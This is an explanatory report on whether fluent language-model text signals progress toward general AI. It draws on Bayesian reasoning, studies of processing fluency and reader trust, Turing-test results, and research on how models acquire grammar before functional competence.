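# Is fluent, coherent text a reliable sign of progress toward general AI?

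## What is being inferred, and from what

Large language models, the computer programs behind chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Their answers usually read well, and many people take this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, is getting close. Others point to false statements in the same answers and conclude that AGI is not close.

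In August 2020, three months after OpenAI first described its language model GPT-3, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis asked in MIT Technology Review whether it was "an important step toward artificial general intelligence". Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University and a founder of AI companies; Davis is a computer scientist at the same university. In their article, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they noted that the system's fluency felt like a significant advance to many people, but answered, "We doubt it". After trying prompts about grape juice, a dinner table and some dry cleaning, they judged the model's English excellent and its grasp of the world poor. Six months later, the same magazine published a more hopeful article. *Why GPT-3 is the best and worst of AI right now* (2021) described large language models as a big step toward AI that can understand the human world, though its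 subtitle left open whether the mastery of English was an illusion.

### Four qualities of an answer

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant why the Moon always shows the same face and gets this reply, invented for the purpose:

> The Moon always shows Earth the same face because it does not rotate. A body that does not rotate keeps one side turned towards whatever it circles, so people on the ground never see the far side. Nobody had seen it until July 1969, when the crew of Apollo 11 flew behind the Moon.

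The reply is fluent, meaning that it is grammatical, idiomatic and easy to read. It is also coherent, since its sentences fit together and stay on one subject without contradicting each other, and the second sentence gives a reason for the first. But it lacks factual accuracy, the share of a text's checkable claims (or, on a test, of a model's answers) that are true. The Moon does rotate, once for every trip around the Earth, which is why the same side always faces us. If it did not rotate, we would see all its sides over the course of an orbit. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959, and the crew of Apollo 8 saw it seven months before Apollo 11 flew.

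A reader can judge whether a text is fluent and coherent just by reading it, but checking its accuracy requires prior knowledge of the subject or a source such as an encyclopedia.

A reader can observe general capability even less directly. Here it means the ability to do many kinds of intellectual task, including unfamiliar ones. Marcus and Davis similarly described a machine that reasons broadly, as people do, without separate training for each task. The term "general-purpose", which is common in policy documents, has a weaker meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a variety of tasks. It describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system does well on difficult tests and fails at some basic tasks. General capability is therefore a matter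 of degree, and two systems can be strong at different kinds of task.

The experts also list what most of their field thinks these systems can and cannot do, based on evidence published before December 2025. They list fluent conversation in many languages as something the systems can do, and writing text free of false statements with very high reliability as something they cannot.

### From text predictor to chat assistant

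Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. After "She poured the tea into her", it might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 25% and "shoe" almost nothing. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model's average prediction loss falls, meaning that it tends to give the actual next token a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To write, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities,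 adds it to the text and runs the prediction again.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that statements in the training text are not labeled as true or false. Training therefore treats false sentences the same way as true ones.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not particularly tend to answer questions. The version of GPT-3 that Marcus and Davis tested was a base model, so they wrote the opening of a passage and it continued from there.

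Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant through several methods with different aims. Supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction training on a far smaller set of carefully chosen texts. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites fine-tuning as a major reason for ChatGPT's early success against similar chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces correct answers on tasks where they can be checked, such as mathematics and code. A reader can tell little from the finished prose about how much training went into pleasing people and how much into getting answers right.

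There is also a system between the model and the reader. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with web access, content filters and a chat window. When it gives an accurate answer about yesterday's news, the accuracy may come from the web search. To judge the model from that answer, one must first work out what the rest of the system contributed.

### Three conclusions from one text

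A person who reads a good answer from a model may conclude that the model is capable. If they compare answers from two models, they may conclude that one is more capable than the other. They may also conclude that the field is progressing towards general AI.

Marcus and Davis rejected all three conclusions in their article. They judged GPT-3 unreliable on physical, biological and social matters, found too little change from its predecessor, GPT-2, and doubted that it marked a step towards general intelligence. One can accept some of these judgements and reject others, because a model may be clearly better than its predecessor and still be unfit for any job that matters. The claim about the field's progress also requires that the improvement in question lead towards general capability at all. Marcus and Davis disputed this premise because, in their view, more data produced a closer approximation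 to language, which is different from trustworthy intelligence.

Fluency is a proxy, something easy to observe that people use to judge something hard to observe. A proxy can support one of these conclusions and fail to support another. Height is a fair guide to age among children but not among adults, and fluency has similarly become less informative as models have improved. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) compares five continuations of the words "The meaning of life is". The oldest method, a table of three-word sequences from *Moby-Dick*, produces gibberish, as does a recurrent neural network, the leading design of the mid-2010s. GPT-2 produces grammatical sentences that make only partial sense. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both produce answers that a person could plausibly have written. Five samples are only an illustration, but someone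 could have used fluency to track progress from the recurrent network to GPT-3, and would have needed another measure to rank GPT-3 against GPT-4.

Much of the more recent improvement is of a kind that ordinary prose hides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have improved most in mathematics, coding and science. The experts include a pair of answers to a riddle, adapted from real ones, in which polish points the wrong way. The riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without reasoning steps answers "sugar cube", justifies each line in turn and ends with praise for the wordplay. A reasoning system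 tries pencils, coffee beans and candles, produces one badly muddled sentence about them, and settles on the coffee bean, which is right. Anyone grading for smoothness would have picked the sugar cube. (How often that happens is another matter, and one riddle cannot tell.)

### How much fluency can tell

Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that whatever is good at language must also be good at thinking. The weak word is "must". A more modest claim survives the objection: fluent text might make capability more probable without guaranteeing it. How much more probable is a question for Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of an observation. In its simplest form it reads:

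odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take as the hypothesis that a system can do a certain job, say preparing a small firm's accounts, and as the observation that it writes fluently. Then:

likelihood ratio = P(fluent text, if the system can do the job) ÷ P(fluent text, if it cannot)

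All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose 20 of 100 systems can do the job and 80 cannot. Before anyone reads a system's text, the probability that it can do the job is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

In the first scenario, a capable system writes fluently with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.01. On average, 18 of the 20 capable systems and 0.8 of the 80 incapable ones write fluently, so about 96% of the fluent systems (18 out of 18.8) can do the job.

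Now suppose that 99% of capable systems and 95% of incapable ones write fluently. Out of 100 systems, 20 of them capable, about 20 capable systems and 76 incapable ones would write fluently. A fluent system picked at random would then have about a 21% chance of being able to do the job, compared with 20% before the reader saw its writing.

| | Incapable systems rarely write well | Nearly all systems write well |
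|---|---|---|
| Fluent text, if the system can do the job | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Fluent text, if it cannot | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 1.04 |
| Probability of capability after fluent text | 96% | 21% |
| Probability of capability after clumsy text | 2.5% | 4.8% |

Capable systems are slightly more likely to write well in the right-hand column than in the left, but fluency is still weak evidence there because incapable systems also write well with probability 0.95. Even if every capable system wrote well, fluency would raise the probability that a system is capable from 20% to only 20.8%. To raise it to one half, the likelihood ratio must reach 4, so no more than about a quarter of incapable systems could write well.

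In the bottom row of the table, where nearly every system writes well, good prose provides almost no information, but bad prose is still informative. The probability for a system that cannot write a clear paragraph falls from 20% to about 5%. Fluency can therefore remain useful as a minimum requirement long after it has stopped distinguishing one system from another.

The share of incapable systems that write well matters most, and it also changes over time. Mahowald and colleagues regard the grammatical ability of models since roughly 2018 as different in kind from that of earlier ones. A rule of thumb that worked for older programs, or for human writers, can fail even when the reader applies it exactly as before. Comparisons between models follow the same formula, with "B's answers read better than A's" as the observation. If more capable models do not tend to produce answers that read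 better, the ratio is close to 1 and the observation gives almost no evidence that B is more capable.

The formula also applies to factual mistakes. The observation is then a false statement, and its weight as evidence depends on how much more often incapable systems make false statements than capable ones do. Ehud Reiter's *In 2019 LM output was fluent but not trustworthy* (2024) is a useful example, though dated. Reiter, who teaches natural language generation (getting computers to write text, often from data), had told his students that language models produce very fluent text whose content nobody can trust. He then realised he had said much the same thing five years earlier. He granted that the models of February 2024 made fewer mistakes, and that GPT-4's content was much better than that of a typical academic system of 2019. He suspected that most of the gain came from the sheer amount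 of engineering, but admitted he had no data on this.

Reiter's unchanged summary was right for his purposes, because where accuracy matters, a person has to check the text as long as any mistakes remain. He also wondered whether five years of the same summary pointed to a fundamental limitation, but that inference is much weaker. "Makes mistakes" applies equally to a system that errs in every paragraph and one that errs once in a hundred pages, so the phrase can stay the same while the error rate falls a long way.

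We need evidence of what capable and incapable systems produce, not just arithmetic, to determine which column of the table describes the systems now in use. We need the same evidence to determine whether their factual mistakes change the odds where their fluency does not.

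## How readers judge ability from prose

Almost everyone who reads a chat model's answer judges it by impression rather than by working out a likelihood ratio. The impression forms in stages. The text is easy to read, and the reader takes that ease as a sign that the text is true or that whoever produced it knows the subject. The reader then assumes that someone who can handle this subject can handle others. Psychologists studied the earlier stages long before chat models existed, but mostly with trivia statements and recorded lectures, so their results apply only partly to chat models.

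### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes something in "processing fluency". This is the reader's experience, whereas this report uses "fluency" for a property of the text. Well-written text produces that ease, but so do many other things. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists strong contrast between letters and background, readable handwriting and fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) adds repetition, rhyme and coherence. According to Reber and Unkelbach, people seem unable to tell these sources apart, so they can mistake the ease that comes from a clear font for the ease that comes from having met a fact before.

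Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether ease of reading alone makes a statement seem true. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, either in colours that stood out clearly (red and blue) or in fainter ones (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

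The effect was small, though, at d = 0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, in Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*. Repetition has a larger effect, averaging 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies that Silva and colleagues cite. Other experiments on ease of reading have found effects from 0.12 to 1.65, so the strength of the habit depends a great deal on how the experiment is set up.

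Warnings do not reliably stop familiar statements from seeming true. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1992 experiment in which Begg and colleagues told people that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice was false, or the reverse. In a later session, people judged statements from the "false" voice to be true more often than new statements. The statements still felt familiar, but people no longer remembered which voice they had come from.

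Reber and Unkelbach argue from Bayes' rule that the ease of processing a statement is a reliable cue to its truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. Repetition also tends to favor the truth, because a fact has one true version and many false ones. Suppose 40 out of 100 people give the right year for the Great Fire of London, 1666, and the other 60 are spread evenly over twenty wrong years. A listener hears 1666 forty times and each wrong year three times, so the right year becomes the most familiar even though most of the answers were wrong.

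Good prose is a weaker sign of truth. People who take trouble over their sentences often take trouble over their facts too, but a chat model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, as in the reply about the Moon. A reader who trusts the model's text because it reads easily is relying on a cue learned from human writers.

Experiments suggest that people can learn to distrust text that is easy to read, within limits. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, people judged statements easy enough for them to know the answer, and learned after each one whether they had been right. For some of them, every clearly printed statement was false and every faint one was true. Afterwards, this group tended to believe faint statements. Silva and colleagues found that people had more difficulty learning to distrust repeated statements than clearly printed ones, and that distrust of clear print did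 not extend to repeated statements when both varied together. Their participants also saw "correct" or "wrong" after every training item, feedback that users of a chat model do not get.

Readers' familiarity with fluent machine text may instead explain part of how they judge it. Hansen and colleagues found in 2008 that ease of reading had the most effect on whether people judged a statement true when it came as a surprise, after a series of statements that were harder to read. If the same holds for chat models, their fluency would have impressed readers most when readers still expected clumsy text from computers, and it should impress them less as good machine prose becomes common.

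### The fluent lecturer

Fluent delivery also affects what people think of a speaker. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, showed students one of two short videos in which an instructor explained a scientific concept using the same script. In one video the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly from her notes. Students who saw the fluent version rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective. They also expected to remember more of the explanation, but did not remember significantly more when tested.

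Later experiments also showed that fluent instruction raises students' confidence in their learning, but their results on actual learning differ. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found no learning benefit in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) returned to the 2013 design in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* and found that delivery can affect learning as well. A smooth explanation may therefore be a better one in some cases. But because the words were identical, the difference between the videos gave no information about how well the instructor knew the subject, yet students still judged her competence by it.

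Readers may also judge their own understanding by how clear the prose is. Someone who reads a clear account of why the Moon always shows the same face may feel that they understand it, and will then be less likely to look it up.

### How little it takes

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that held conversations by rearranging what the user typed. It picked the highest-ranked keyword in the user's sentence, then used one rule to split the sentence around that keyword and another to fit some of the pieces into a template. In Weizenbaum's example, the user typed "It seems that you hate me". The program matched this to the pattern "… you … me", kept the word between "you" and "me", and put it into the template "What makes you think I … you" to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please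 go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier.

Most of the good English in a conversation with ELIZA came from Weizenbaum or from the user. Still, he reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

Joseph Weizenbaum's choice of role for ELIZA explains much of why users thought it understood them. The best-known version of the program played a psychotherapist, because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users supplied the purpose and the knowledge themselves, and the program only had to avoid contradicting them.

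Fluent prose makes a system seem capable to a reader who cooperates with it. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In friendly conversation, an ordinary person has a simple exchange with a system and cannot tell it from a human, or does not care to. In aggressive probing, an expert looks for abilities the system lacks. Rapaport thinks that people who accept the AI-written summary at the top of a Google search as the answer are already judging the system in the friendly way, whether or not they realise it.

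### Skimming and close reading

GPT-2 wrote far better text than ELIZA, but the samples OpenAI published in 2019 still depended on friendly readers to seem coherent. Sarah Constantin, a writer trained in mathematics, found that they looked entirely normal when she skimmed them. A story about discovering unicorns read like a science press release, and a battle scene read like a fantasy novel. When she concentrated, she noticed contradictions and other mistakes. The scientist in the unicorn story names the animals after their distinctive horn, but in the next sentence they have four horns. In the battle scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a report on the revival of John F. Kennedy's brain, scientists take a sample from his upper chest. OpenAI had chosen these samples for their quality, and some of Constantin's acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them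 to look for flaws.

Her own attention wandered too. She read a passage on Spanish history with interest and immediately saw that it was absurd, but a passage on video games bored her and seemed fine to her.

One commenter on her essay suggested that skimming readers correct mistakes in a text without noticing, much as they read past a doubled "the", and so find the text more consistent than it is. If so, some of the coherence they see comes from them, as it did with ELIZA. Another commenter said that he had taken the slips for sloppy writing.

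Close reading was a good way to catch GPT-2's mistakes because most of them were incoherent. It works less well on current models, which rarely contradict themselves within two sentences, as GPT-2 did about the number of horns on a unicorn. It is little help in spotting a coherent falsehood, such as the reply about the Moon.

Constantin connected her experience to an essay by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson had graded student essays for eighteen years, and he thought the median student mostly learned which words go together and which combinations sound good. He said most students usually get an exam question wrong when going by association leads to a different answer than understanding the underlying structure. He called talk based on such associations "babbling" and found it in polite conversation, inspirational lectures and the remarks of public intellectuals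 on subjects they do not understand. If he is right, fluent text was a poor sign of understanding even before machines could produce it.

Constantin claimed that conversation does not reveal reasoning ability even in people. She had interviewed job applicants who all struck her as bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple mathematics problem. Those who solved it had seemed no brighter than the rest. She had also graded mathematics tests taken by teachers, who were very poor at formal reasoning but witty and engaging after hours.

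Several commenters disagreed. One was confident that he could sort most of a group of nine people, with IQs spread evenly between 70 and 130, into the correct half after a few minutes with each. Another listed signs to look for, such as whether a person can learn an unfamiliar concept and apply it to a new case on the spot, or explain a chain of several causes. A third replied that people often mistake slang or imperfect English for low intelligence.

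All of this is anecdote, but the two sides may be describing different things. Job applicants have usually been screened before the interview, and if they all make a good impression, an interviewer can't use it to tell the strong from the weak. The commenter's sample, which runs from 70 to 130, contains far larger differences. His list also consists of small tests of reasoning that take place in conversation, while Constantin was writing about how people come across. Chat models are more like her applicants than the commenter's nine people, because nearly all the models now write well. His list suggests judging a model instead by giving it something new to work with and seeing what it does.

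### Turing tests

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. In its usual three-party form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that a language model had passed this test. A longer version of their study appeared in a scientific journal in 2026.

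*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the original experiments involved 126 students and 158 people from an online recruitment platform, with five-minute conversations. A replication with 205 new participants used fifteen-minute conversations. Some of the models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The percentages show how often judges picked the machine as the human, so a machine indistinguishable from a person would score about 50%.

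| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |

These results provide a lot of information about how the models converse but little about their ability. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its knowledge or abilities. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, but it did no better than ELIZA. GPT-5 came out a year after LLaMa-3.1 and was much stronger at mathematics and coding, but it scored only three points higher in the longer conversations.

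The judges' methods explain this. Most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to take a partner for human if it made small typing errors, did not know something or answered informally. Polished, knowledgeable prose therefore counted against a machine in this test, whereas readers of a chat assistant's answers tend to count it in the assistant's favour. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

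Turing meant at least part of the imitation game to be more demanding. Rapaport points out that he compared it to an oral examination, which can reveal whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". An examiner who keeps changing the question might well rank GPT-5 above LLaMa-3.1, but would need to know the subject and would be grading the answers rather than guessing who wrote them.

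### Longer explanations

People who use a chat assistant know they are talking to a machine and need to decide whether to believe it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants multiple-choice and short-answer questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

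Participants who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Their confidence also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This resembles the result with the fluent lecturer, except that participants here were judging the models' answers rather than their own memory.

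Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues had the models word their explanations to match their internal confidence, with more doubt where the probability was low. Readers can therefore make good use of signs of doubt if the text contains them, and whether it does depends on post-training.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models answer more such questions correctly, which may have reduced the overestimation, because readers who trust nearly every answer are wrong less often when more of the answers are correct. The effect of length comes from the readers, so there is less reason to expect it to have changed.

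### From one answer to other tasks

The last stage, inferring skill at other tasks from skill at one, is fairly reliable for people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest, and psychologists have since found the same pattern across many tests. People also normally learn to write well about a subject by studying it. Someone who writes clearly about kidney failure has usually spent years studying medicine, and learned the vocabulary together with the doses, the exceptions and the signs that a patient is getting worse. A reader can therefore infer a good deal of the writer's medical knowledge from the prose.

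A language model learns the vocabulary and style of nearly every profession in the same pretraining run. It also learns some of the knowledge, but readers cannot assume that it knows as much about a field as a person who writes the same way would.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people a question and whether a respondent had got it right, then asked whether the same respondent would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements were regular enough for a program to predict them, so people generalise from one answer to others in a consistent way. Their generalisations were accurate when the respondent was a person, but much less so when it was a language model. People also revised their expectations of a model more after a wrong answer than after a right one.

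The practical consequence is odd. Where mistakes are expensive, people use a model only for the questions on which they trust it most, and Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, GPT-4 among them, can do worse than weaker ones on exactly those questions. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Take 100 questions, of which people are willing to hand over the 50 that look safest:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
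|---|---|---|
| Correct out of all 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Correct out of the 50 that people hand over | 44 | 49 |
| Correct out of the other 50 | 46 | 11 |

The stronger model makes far fewer mistakes overall, but it makes six on the questions people rely on it to answer, while the weaker model makes one. The weaker model fails on questions that look hard, as a person would, and its users already answer those themselves.

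## What a model has to learn before it writes fluently

A language model may learn to write fluently long before it acquires other abilities, or it may acquire them all together. Researchers can check which happens by saving copies of a model during pretraining and testing each one, or by training a model on very little text and seeing which abilities it lacks. The earlier a model becomes fluent, the weaker its fluency is as evidence that it has the other abilities.

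### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide skill with language into two kinds. The first, formal linguistic competence, is command of a language's rules and patterns. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, which words fit into which slots, and how words combine into sentences. In "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep," for example, English speakers make the verb agree with "dogs," even though the singular "bedroom" stands right before it. They also know exceptions, such as that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine even though "a days" is wrong.

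Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on logic and mathematics, knowledge of facts and everyday life, the ability to keep track of what has happened in a story or conversation, and social understanding. A listener needs social understanding to work out whether someone who says "Water!" is thirsty or has just spotted a stream. Ordinary conversation requires all of these abilities, but people also use them without language.

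The division comes from neuroscience. Brain scans show that a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences. It does not respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what another person believes. Logic and arithmetic engage a different network, even when the problem is put in words.

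Brain damage provides a second kind of evidence. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, can still speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and this loss shows up even in tests that use pictures.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) cite critics of this account in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others doubt that the two kinds of language use can be separated at all. Even if the account is right about people, a language model need not be organised like a brain. For judging models, the division is mainly useful as a reason to test the two kinds of competence separately.

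Mahowald and colleagues give an example of how a model can learn the form of a sentence without fully grasping its meaning. Language models have proved sensitive to the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but some had trouble with the obvious inference that if the syntax improves, so do the semantics.

### From *Moby-Dick* to GPT-4

Mahowald and colleagues compare five continuations of "The meaning of life is", which show that models produce grammatical text before they produce text that makes sense. In the output of the 3-gram model, a table of three-word sequences from *Moby-Dick*, the meaning of life "is gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". The recurrent network's continuation starts better, with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", but then stops making sense.

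Mahowald and colleagues conclude that models acquire much of their formal competence, or command of a language's rules, at about the size of GPT-2, and that it plateaus at a high level in later models. GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects and attaches a relative clause to the right noun, but it also writes "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but means almost nothing. GPT-3 calls the meaning of life a mystery that each of us must solve, and GPT-4 calls it subjective and lists some places where people find it.

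The prompt is easy because a platitude is a good answer to it. The samples also come from models that differ in size, design and training text all at once, so we need controlled experiments to find out which of these mattered and how long the gap between writing grammatically and making sense lasts.

### How much text it takes

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compares versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that fills in missing words anywhere in a sentence instead of adding words at the end. Twelve small versions learned from 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, and the standard version learned from about 30 billion.

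One of their tests was BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. After 100 million words, the models were within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and 300 times as much text added only 6 more. On tests of common sense and general language understanding, the improvement came much later:

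| What the models learned | Words of training text |
|---|---|
| Agreement, as between subject and verb | nearly all the gain between 1 and 10 million |
| Grammar that links distant parts of a sentence, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?" | 90% of the gain between 1 and 100 million |
| Using common sense to decide what a pronoun refers to | clear gain only between 1 and 30 billion |
| Five language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE test | for most, fastest gain after 1 billion; four show no clear levelling off at 30 billion |

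The table is imperfect evidence, because the point at which a score levels off depends partly on how hard the test is, and choosing between two sentences is easier than many tasks. The pronoun results were also noisy, and the models learned some grammar late or not at all. Even the standard RoBERTa did not properly learn the rule that makes "Nobody ate more than two cookies" acceptable and "Nobody ate at least two cookies" odd. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) nevertheless reports a similar pattern. On three of six sets of grammar tests, models trained on less text did as well as or better than those trained on more, while more text generally helped on practical tasks.

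A child hears about 10 to 100 million words, and the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on about that much text. Mahowald and colleagues report that one model from the contest scored 86% on BLiMP, where people score 89%. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, the winners did better in the contest's evaluation than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on vastly more text. Models therefore probably need less text to learn grammar than they did when Zhang and colleagues measured it, because developers have found better ways to train on small amounts.

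Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate contest that allows 102 million Chinese words and also tests knowledge of the written characters. Most of the world's languages have far less text to learn from, so fluency in one of them may still be an achievement for a model.

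### The order of learning in a single model

Researchers can study what a model learns first by comparing models trained on different amounts of text, or by following one model through its training, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) did in *Probing Across Time*. They trained their own copy of RoBERTa, saved it at about 62 points during training, and tested each saved copy on grammar, facts, common sense and simple reasoning.

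On a set of grammatical labelling tasks, such as marking each word as a noun or a verb, the model made 97% of its total improvement in the first 20% of training. It took 36% of training to reach that point on BLiMP, a grammar test, and more than half on most of the tests of facts and common sense. On many of the reasoning tests, it did not improve steadily. It did no better than chance at picking the larger of two objects. On questions like whether a chicken always, sometimes or never has horns, it scored best before training began.

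Liu and colleagues found the same order when they trained on Wikipedia alone, on news or on stories, and with 4, 12 or 36 gigabytes of text. The choice of text mattered most for facts, which the model learned very slowly from stories. Tripling the amount of Wikipedia text made little difference, even to facts that came from Wikipedia, while a larger and more varied collection helped with everything.

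These percentages measure how quickly the model approached its own best score, which may have been low. RoBERTa was small by later standards, with 125 million parameters (weights), so its failure at reasoning is weak evidence of what pretraining can teach a larger model.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found a similar order in models that do write text. They tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and all learned from the same 300 billion tokens, using 34 copies of each saved during training. They measured formal competence with BLiMP and another grammar test, and functional competence with six tests, including ones on school science, everyday physical problems and social situations.

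Formal competence levelled off relatively early in training, while functional competence appeared later and kept growing. The three smallest models, with up to 160 million parameters, did no better than chance on many functional tests, so AlKhamissi and colleagues left them out of that part of the analysis. Untrained models did somewhat better than chance on the grammar tests, which may mean that models can score a few points using something simpler than grammar.

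AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the models' internal activity on a text to try to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening to it. These predictions tended to improve with a model's grammar and were less closely linked to its functional competence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the match with brain activity peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training. After that, the models kept improving on science questions and everyday problems but did not resemble the brain's language network any more closely.

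### A small world in good English

Small models write badly, even though grammar seems to take little capacity to learn. Models the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters, can rarely keep a text consistent beyond a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) suspected that the reason was the breadth of the training text. A model that learns from the web has to learn a huge number of facts, names and subjects as well as English.

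To separate the two, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories that a child of three or four could understand. Without further constraints, the models kept producing the same stories, so Eldan and Li required each story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from a list of about 1,500 simple words. They then trained very small models on the stories, each in at most 30 hours on a single chip.

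To grade the models, the researchers wrote about 50 story openings, many ending mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 marked the completions out of 10 as if a pupil had written them. "Consistency" here means how well a completion fits the opening.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TinyStories | 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
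| Trained on TinyStories | 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| Trained on TinyStories | 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| Trained on TinyStories | 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

Eldan and Li found that a model with 2.5 million parameters scored higher for its English than one about 300 times its size. A model with 28 million parameters nearly matched GPT-4's score for grammar, but not for creativity. Grammar scores also levelled off earlier in training than scores for consistency or creativity.

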